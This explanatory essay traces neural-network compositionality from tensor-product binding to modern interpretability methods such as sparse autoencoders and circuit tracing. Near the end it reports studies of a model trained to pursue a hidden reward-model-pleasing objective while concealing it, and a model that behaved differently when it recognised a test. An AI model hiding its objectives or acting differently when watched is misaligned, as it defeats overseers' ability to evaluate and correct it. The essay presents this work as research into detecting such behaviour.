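Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a general method for giving network codes parts. He described a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary fills the role of loved. To keep the example small, the verb stays fixed, and each filler and role is a pair of numbers:

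- John: (3, 1)
- Mary: (1, 2)
- lover: (1, 1)
- loved: (1, −1)

To bind John to the role of lover, the network multiplies each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers. The result, a tensor product written John ⊗ lover, takes up four units. The code for the sentence is the sum of its bindings.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary ⊗ loved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
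| Sum: John loves Mary | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| For comparison: Mary loves John | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

If the network added the codes for the two names, it would get (4, 3) for both sentences, so the result would not show who loves whom.

The network recovers the lover using the pair (½, ½), whose dot product is 1 with the role of lover and 0 with the role of loved. Applying this pair to the first two units gives 4 × ½ + 2 × ½ = 3, and applying it to the last two gives 3 × ½ − 1 × ½ = 1. The result, (3, 1), is John. The pair (½, −½) recovers Mary in the same way.

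Smolensky proved that this works perfectly as long as the roles are linearly independent, which means that no role is a weighted sum of the others. A cruder method uses the role's numbers to recover its filler, and it is accurate only if the roles are also at right angles, as they are here. If the role of loved were (1, 0) instead, the code for "John loves Mary" would be (4, 3, 3, 1). After scaling, the crude method would return (3.5, 2) for the lover, which is John plus half of Mary.

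The method needs many units. With 100 units for words and ten for roles, a simple sentence takes 1,000. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", John is the lover within Bill's thought, so the network has to bind him twice, which takes 10,000 units. A network of fixed size can store larger structures, but the fillers it recovers become less accurate as the structures grow.

Smolensky also showed that designers had been using special cases of the tensor product for years. In NETtalk's input, each unit stands for one letter in one position. The 1986 past-tense network bound each sound to its neighbours, although its designers discarded many of the units that a full tensor product would need.

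### Changing a sentence without unpacking it

Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that parts of this kind could have no causal effect. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but the four units do not contain John's code, (3, 1). According to Chalmers, they held that a process can respond to structure only if the representation strings together explicit copies of its parts.

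One reply is that the network can always extract John first. Chalmers thought this valid but uninteresting, because a network that has to take every sentence apart before using it is essentially implementing a symbol system.

In the four-unit example, changing the signs of units 2 and 4 turns the code for "John loves Mary" into the code for "Mary loves John". This swaps the roles without producing the code for either name, and it works for any pair of names, including names the designer adds later. So a process can respond to the structure of a code even when the code contains no explicit copies of its parts.

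Chalmers showed that a network could learn an operation of this sort. He encoded his sentences with Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller hidden layer. Chalmers's version had three groups of 13 input units, 13 hidden units and three groups of 13 output units. The hidden units had to hold enough information to reproduce all three items, so their pattern of activity served as a code for the triple.

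Because this code is as long as the code for one word, it can itself be one of the items in another triple. "John love Michael" takes a single step. The passive, "Michael is loved by John", takes three:

1. Compress "is", "love" and a blank into one code.
2. Compress "by", "John" and a blank into another.
3. Compress "Michael" and these two codes into a code for the sentence.

The second half of the network decodes a sentence by undoing the encoding steps in reverse order. The code stays the same length however deeply phrases are nested, so the 13 units have to hold more information as the nesting deepens, and errors eventually build up.

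Chalmers then trained a separate network to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive in one pass, decoding the result only to check it. According to *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, this network made no mistakes on sentences new to it if the memory had already learned to encode every sentence, but the memory generalised poorly when it had learned only a sample. The paper attributes this to Chalmers's choice of codes for the words and reports perfect generalisation with different ones. This supports the memory's ability to generalise, but it also means that some of the success came from the designer's code, as it did in the dispute over the past tense.

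### Does systematicity have to be guaranteed?

In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* observed that it was generally unclear whether models like these met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. One reason is that connectionists had built networks that could behave systematically, while Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an explanation of why minds always do. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" only if it also represented "Mary loves John", but objected that he could just as easily wire one to represent "John loves Mary" only if it also represented *The Last of the Mohicans*. They argued that if systematicity is a law of thought, a theory has to explain why thought must be systematic.

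The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa and others pointed out that symbol systems fail this test too. A grammar that builds sentences from a name, a verb and another name will produce both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". But a grammar can also have separate lists of names for lovers and for the people they love. If John is only on the first list and Mary only on the second, the grammar produces "John loves Mary" but not the reverse, even though its sentences have parts and its rules respond to them. So the second premise needs the extra assumption that minds have the right kind of grammar.

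This weakens the original argument more than any particular network did. It also means both sides have to explain how evolution or learning gives minds the right rules or the right weights.

For networks, systematicity is therefore a question about training. In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley asked whether a network could handle a word in a grammatical position where that word had never appeared during training. He examined six models, including those of Smolensky, Pollack and Chalmers, and found no clear demonstration that any of them could.

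The four-unit code shows why this is difficult. Suppose an output unit learns to respond to John as lover, so its weights match that binding, (3, 3, 1, 1). John as loved is (3, −3, 1, −1), which gives the unit a total input of 9 − 9 + 1 − 1 = 0, so nothing it has learned about John carries over to his new role. If the role of loved were (1, 0), the total would be 10, half of what John as lover produces. But these overlapping roles made the crude method confuse John with Mary. Making roles easier to tell apart makes it harder for learning to spread from one to another.

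### Jumping twice

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands with the actions they call for. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest, dividing the set in several ways:

| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | Over 99% |
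| "Jump" by itself, and all commands without "jump" | Longer commands with "jump" | About 1% |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 or more | About 21% |

In the second test, the networks had seen "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and had learned the command "jump", but they could not carry out "jump twice". The first test shows that they could represent such commands. They failed because nothing in their training penalised them for treating "jump" as a special case instead of like the other verbs.

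SCAN is no longer a difficult test. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues reported that a large language model got over 99% of the longer commands right when given only 14 examples and a prompt that led it to break each command into simpler ones. This result is weaker evidence of systematicity than it appears, because the researchers supplied the method for breaking commands down and the benchmark had been public for four years.

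### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni returned to the question in 2023 with a different kind of training, called meta-learning. They trained a transformer on many small tasks, each with its own invented language. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "do the previous thing three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. In the next task, the words meant something else, so memorising their meanings did not help. To succeed, the network had to work out the meanings from a few worked examples shown with each new instruction, then recombine them.

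Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of problem. After studying 14 examples, people gave the answer the rules required about 81% of the time, compared with about 82% for the network. The network also made similar mistakes, such as translating each word into one circle in order, but Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in the answers they trained it on, which makes the resemblance less surprising. When they applied the same approach to SCAN, the network got more than 99% of the longer "jump" commands right, but none right when the answers were longer than those in its training.

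Tim Woydt and colleagues criticised the study in a 2025 position paper, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They argued that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of the meta-learning task, and concluded that no neural network had yet learned human-like systematic compositionality.

The failure on longer answers supports the first part of this criticism. People who can say "twice" and "three times" do not usually stop at the longest sequence they have practised. But the comparison with people also counts against requiring perfection, since the human participants departed from the rules in about a fifth of their answers. The study is most useful as a reply to Fodor and McLaughlin. It shows that a network can become systematic because its training rewards systematicity, even if its architecture does not guarantee it. The experiment did not test whether children get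 enough practice of this sort for the same explanation to apply to them.

### Looking for the parts

Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a network has the kind of parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn said were missing, and researchers began looking for them inside networks early on. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)*, a lecture page, describes a case study in which researchers trained a memory with 30 hidden units on 100 two- and three-word sentences, then trained separate detectors on its codes. These detectors were an early form of probe and had the same limits as other probes.

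In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether recurrent networks had learned to use tensor products without being designed to. They trained networks in which an encoder compressed a list of digits into one code and a decoder wrote the list out again. They then searched for digit vectors and position vectors whose tensor products added up to approximately the same code. When they gave the decoder this approximation instead of the original code, it still wrote out the correct list nearly every time, provided they had chosen a suitable way of representing position.

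Four models trained on real sentences showed much less evidence of structure. McCoy and colleagues could approximate their codes almost as well by adding up the word vectors, ignoring order. By this measure, the codes for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would be nearly the same. Networks can therefore learn structured codes, but they do not reliably do so when their task requires little structure.

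Paul Soulos and colleagues (2020) applied a similar method to a network that had learned SCAN commands. They subtracted the vector for one word in a role and added the vector for another word in the same role, and the network's output changed as their analysis predicted. Because no single unit held either word, this is the best answer so far to the claim that parts have no effects unless they are explicit.

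A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each word it reads, so it represents "John" and "Mary" more explicitly than the codes of 1990 did. But it still has to record which name goes with which fact. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models do this in 2023. Given a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the models seemed to add one tag to the activations for Alice and France and a different tag to those for Bob and Thailand. The tags were directions in the activations, like the features discussed earlier. When the researchers replaced Alice's tag with Bob's, the models answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok.

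This kind of tagging is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn required, because the same name can take any tag and later processing responds to the tag. It is also close to Smolensky's scheme of fillers and roles, although it adds the filler and role together instead of multiplying them.

In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the tags only partly explain the models' behavior. They tested nine language models on ten tasks, such as answering "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and the foods they love. The models partly relied on position, looking up the person in the same place in the list as the pie. This worked well for short lists but became unreliable in the middle of long ones. The models compensated by also using the word "pie" itself to find the person, and by using a direct pointer to the answer.

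In a symbol system, the tenth pair in a list should be as easy to look up as the first. These results better fit Smolensky's expectation that symbols would describe only approximately what a network does. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could blame limited resources, as the two did for people's trouble with deeply nested sentences. Limited resources would explain a single method that gets worse as lists grow, but these models combine several methods, and how much they rely on each depends on where the answer is in the list.

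## How much of a present-day language model can be read?

Researchers found the tags that link a name to a fact because they tested for that particular mechanism. Reading a whole model would also require finding mechanisms that nobody had thought to test for. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe reverse-engineering a network as the main aim of research on internal mechanisms, but note that most of this work covers only parts of the task. The most thorough attempts start with a sparse autoencoder or a similar method, which produces a list of features that researchers did not specify in advance.

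### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions that a model in superposition would use for its features. Given an activation x, which is a list of numbers with one for each unit, its encoder calculates a strength for every item in a dictionary:

z = relu(Wx + b).

Its decoder then uses the strengths to rebuild the activation,

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a direction of length 1. A dictionary item therefore consists of a direction and the encoder weights that determine when it comes on. Training adjusts both to minimise

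|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero so that a person has only a few items to consider at a time. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

The penalty also distorts the dictionary. Suppose an activation has strength 1 along one item's direction and λ is 0.2. The total is smallest when the autoencoder records a strength of 0.9. If the true strength is 0.1 or less, the best recorded value is zero, so a weak feature disappears. (Newer designs use other penalties that reduce the first problem.)

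Suppose two features at right angles, "Texas" and "law", are both on with strength 1. Rebuilding the activation from two separate items would take a total strength of 2, while a single item pointing halfway between them would need only 1.41. If the two features often occur together, the penalty therefore favours an item for the pair. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such an item, found in a closely related type of dictionary, that responded to text about law and government in Texas. What counts as one feature thus depends partly on the penalty and the choice of text, as well as on the model.

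The items come without names, so a person or another language model labels each one by looking at the passages in which it is most active and the words it makes more likely. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but their own labels were sometimes wrong. In a study of addition, they took one item to mean that the sum ended in 5, but it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and not to other sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because they could check the item on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. An item labelled "harmful request" can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible case.

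A stricter test is to run the model with the rebuilt activations in place of its own. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million items. The model then predicted only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so what the dictionary left out mattered a good deal to its performance.

### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary doesn't show how its features work together, so Ameisen and Lindsey's team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed circuit tracing. A transformer has layers between its attention steps that process each word separately, and the team trained a dictionary to imitate these layers. Each feature in this dictionary takes the activations at one layer as input and helps to predict the output of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the original layers produces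 a replacement model, whose parts people can try to label.

The imitation is imperfect, so for any given prompt the team keeps the original model's attention and adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce. The result gives exactly the original output, but only because the correction guarantees it. The team then draws an attribution graph, whose points are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible next words. Each line in the graph has a size:

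contribution = activation of the first feature × its weight to the second.

For example, an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 2. A feature's total input is the sum of its contributions, so a researcher can trace an answer back towards the words that led to it. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines. The team's pruning method removes about nine in ten of the points and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

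Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the first, a path led from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The second was a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

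Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it by changing the features' activations in Claude itself:

| Change | Claude's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento |

The last row is the best evidence for the two-step route. If Claude had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would not have produced the capital of California. However, the team suppressed features by giving them negative values, which features never take in normal use. The tests are therefore better evidence of what the features can do to the output than of how much they normally contribute.

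Addition gave a less tidy result. To complete "36+59=", Claude used one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that found its last digit, and combined them to get 95. Small networks similarly combine several circles for modular addition. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but Claude answered 91. The graph had identified the right path, but it did not give a procedure for predicting the answer.

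### About one prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even in the successful cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own judgement of a method they built, on prompts they chose, so it does not mean that anyone can read a quarter of the model.

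Ameisen and colleagues also measured how accurately the features reproduced the original layers' outputs. In a small 18-layer model, 10 million features gave an error of about 11.5%, with 88 active at a time on average. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features and 235 active at a time. The larger number of active features also gave people more to read.

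Errors also build up from layer to layer. When the team ran the small model's replacement without corrections, its most likely next word matched the original's for only 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text. In another test, they made the same change to the original model and to the corrected replacement. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged considerably in later layers.

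Some of the method's failures have a clear cause. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, a model can predict "Sally" by looking back at what followed the first "Aunt". The method takes attention from the original model without explaining it, so the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. In another case, Claude refused a request for malware when the request was written in scrambled letters. The graph for the scrambled words was almost entirely correction, so the team could not trace the cause of the refusal. That failure matters more for safety, because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write unusual prompts.

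Other researchers can now try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing attribution graphs of models with published weights. Neuronpedia, a site that displays the graphs, reports replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations. But a replication on a smaller open model does not show that the one-in-four estimate applies to the largest models.

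### When a simple probe does better

If sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detector had not been trained on. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations and need much less compute to train. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this result and partly because attempts at other tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model, had also failed.

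In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested conditions that should give a dictionary an advantage, such as few training examples or wrong labels. In every condition, probes built on dictionary items did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression. In a post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison. They also warned that better reconstruction may not make a dictionary more useful.

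One likely reason is that an ordinary probe can use everything in an activation, including the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. If the dictionary has merged "harmful" with another feature or dropped it in unusual contexts, a probe built on the dictionary can use only what remains. An ordinary probe also learns from examples of the property that researchers want to detect, whereas a dictionary has to cover every property at once.

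A probe, however, can only find a property that someone has already named. Dictionaries may be more useful for discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that they would help with other tasks. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. They had expected it to write the line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for a planned rhyme.

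Discovery also suffers most from unstable dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model, and changed only the random starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only about 30% of them in common. An unmatched feature may still describe something real, just as two incomplete lists of a country's towns can differ and both be accurate. But researchers can't treat either dictionary as the set of features that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues raise further doubt by reporting that partly random dictionaries do nearly as well on the usual tests as fully trained ones.

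### Training a model to be readable

Developers can train a model with fewer connections instead of working out the parts of a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code and forced nearly all their weights to be zero, so each unit could affect only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, the team removed every part the model didn't need and examined what was left.

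One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that remained was small enough to describe in full:

1. One unit comes on for any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value forward.
3. The output layer uses the copied value to choose the matching mark.

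This is close to the list of steps that MYCIN could print. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability. The team also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. The result shows that training can produce a network with readable parts, but it does not make any model in commercial use easier to read. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether such designs can ever lead to complete understanding.

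### What a model can put into words

A language model will explain its answers when asked, as MYCIN did, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Their graph showed the two parallel paths instead. Barez and colleagues call this confabulation and attribute it partly to training that rewards fluent and helpful text. They recommend checking such explanations by experiment. If an explanation attributes the answer to some piece of information, replacing that information inside the model should change the answer.

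In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for activity that a model was ready to put into words, rather than asking the model for an account of itself. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of slopes that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose raising one activation by 1 raises another in a later layer by 2, and raising that second activation by 1 raises the score for "France" by 3. The slope from the first activation to "France" is then 6, even if the two have no direct connection. Such slopes can show which words an activation makes the model more likely to say later, before it says any of them.

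The team gave the name "J-space" to the activity they found with the lens. Anthropic reports in its summary that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it lost its more complex abilities but could still converse normally, with fluent speech, correct grammar and recall of simple facts.

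This finding is relevant to Minsky's version of the opacity objection because the J-space seems to hold information in a form that many later computations can use. But most of what the model does happens outside it, so even a perfect reading of the J-space would leave most of the model unexplained. Smolensky would have expected that of any system that models intuition.

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. In that theory, most of the brain's processing stays within specialised systems, and a small amount of information becomes conscious when all of them can use it. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's leading proponents, discussed the work with the team in May and June 2026 and then wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They say that the report was still changing during this time,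 partly because of their questions. Their commentary is therefore informed criticism but not a fully independent check. *J-Space*, an outside account that repeats a small example on an open model, concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### The search for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a model's objective when its developers had hidden it. The objective was to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The developers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study, according to which reward models overrate certain things, such as chocolate in recipes. They then rewarded the model for acting on some of these supposed biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases for which it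 had never been rewarded, often following a poem with a verse about having written a poem. It had apparently learned the general objective rather than just the behaviours that were rewarded.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was:

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and its training data | All three found the objective |
| One | Prompts and answers only | Did not find it |

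The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts meant to provoke revealing answers. However, the experiment can't show how much the teams gained from reading the model's activations, because every team with the weights also had the training data, which included documents that openly described the biases. If a model developed an objective without anyone planning it, there might be no such documents to find.

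Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the objective affected the model's answers. A feature representing the biases in the invented study was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same texts when the conversation format was removed. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the probability that the model would begin a verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%. The chocolate habit, however, depended mainly on a direct route from recipes to chocolate that training had created alongside the general objective, and someone who found only the general objective would have missed it. Because Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective, their results show that the method can explain a hidden objective, but not that it would have found this one.

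Anthropic has also used internal evidence when assessing a model for release. Its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report that accompanied the model, described signs that the model behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test, which makes good behaviour in safety tests hard to interpret. The researchers found a direction in the activations linked to recognising a test, suppressed it and examined the model's behaviour again. According to Barez and colleagues, this let the researchers evaluate how the model really behaved. That may be too strong, because suppressing a direction can change other things as well, and people do not use the altered model. The check is still valuable, because much worse behaviour after the change would have been a clear warning to the developers.

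Barez and colleagues describe two newer approaches. In research published in 2026, internal features linked to broad misbehaviour sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did. Other researchers have trained models to disclose hidden objectives, and the models did so with high accuracy. However, researchers can check that accuracy only on objectives they already know about.

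### Complete understanding or useful tools?

These results have divided researchers over what to aim for. Barez and colleagues call the two positions pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. Pragmatic researchers choose a task that stands in for a future safety problem, such as finding a planted objective, and use whatever works best, even if it ignores the inside of the model. Ambitious researchers want a complete account of how a model computes its answers. Barez and colleagues compare them as follows:

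| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of success | Performance on the chosen tasks | Explanations that are faithful and predict behaviour |
| Expected benefit | Short-term | Long-term |
| Ability to handle large models | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception by the model | Medium | High |

The ambitious side argues that partial understanding can never rule out a hidden fault. A detector for harmful intent may work very well even if the model has another dangerous tendency that nobody built a detector for. Rule extraction had the same problem. But the "high" in the last row describes a complete understanding that nobody has achieved for a commercial model. Circuit tracing leaves more than a fifth of the layers' output in Claude 3.5 Haiku unexplained, so it can't rule out a hidden fault either.

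Pragmatic researchers already have some results, including the test-recognition experiment. They also accept that looking inside a model may be unnecessary for some tasks. Barez and colleagues note that instructing a model in its prompt often controls its behaviour better than changing its activations. The weak point of the pragmatic approach is the choice of task. For example, finding an objective that researchers planted matters only if an unplanned one would leave similar traces.

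Each side has partly answered the other's main complaint. Ambitious researchers propose to start with loose measures of how faithful an explanation is and tighten them as methods improve, so that others can judge their progress long before they understand a whole model. Pragmatic researchers use dictionaries and circuits when these outperform simpler methods. The two sides therefore disagree largely about where to put effort while neither approach can guarantee that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues do not regard that choice as a technical question.
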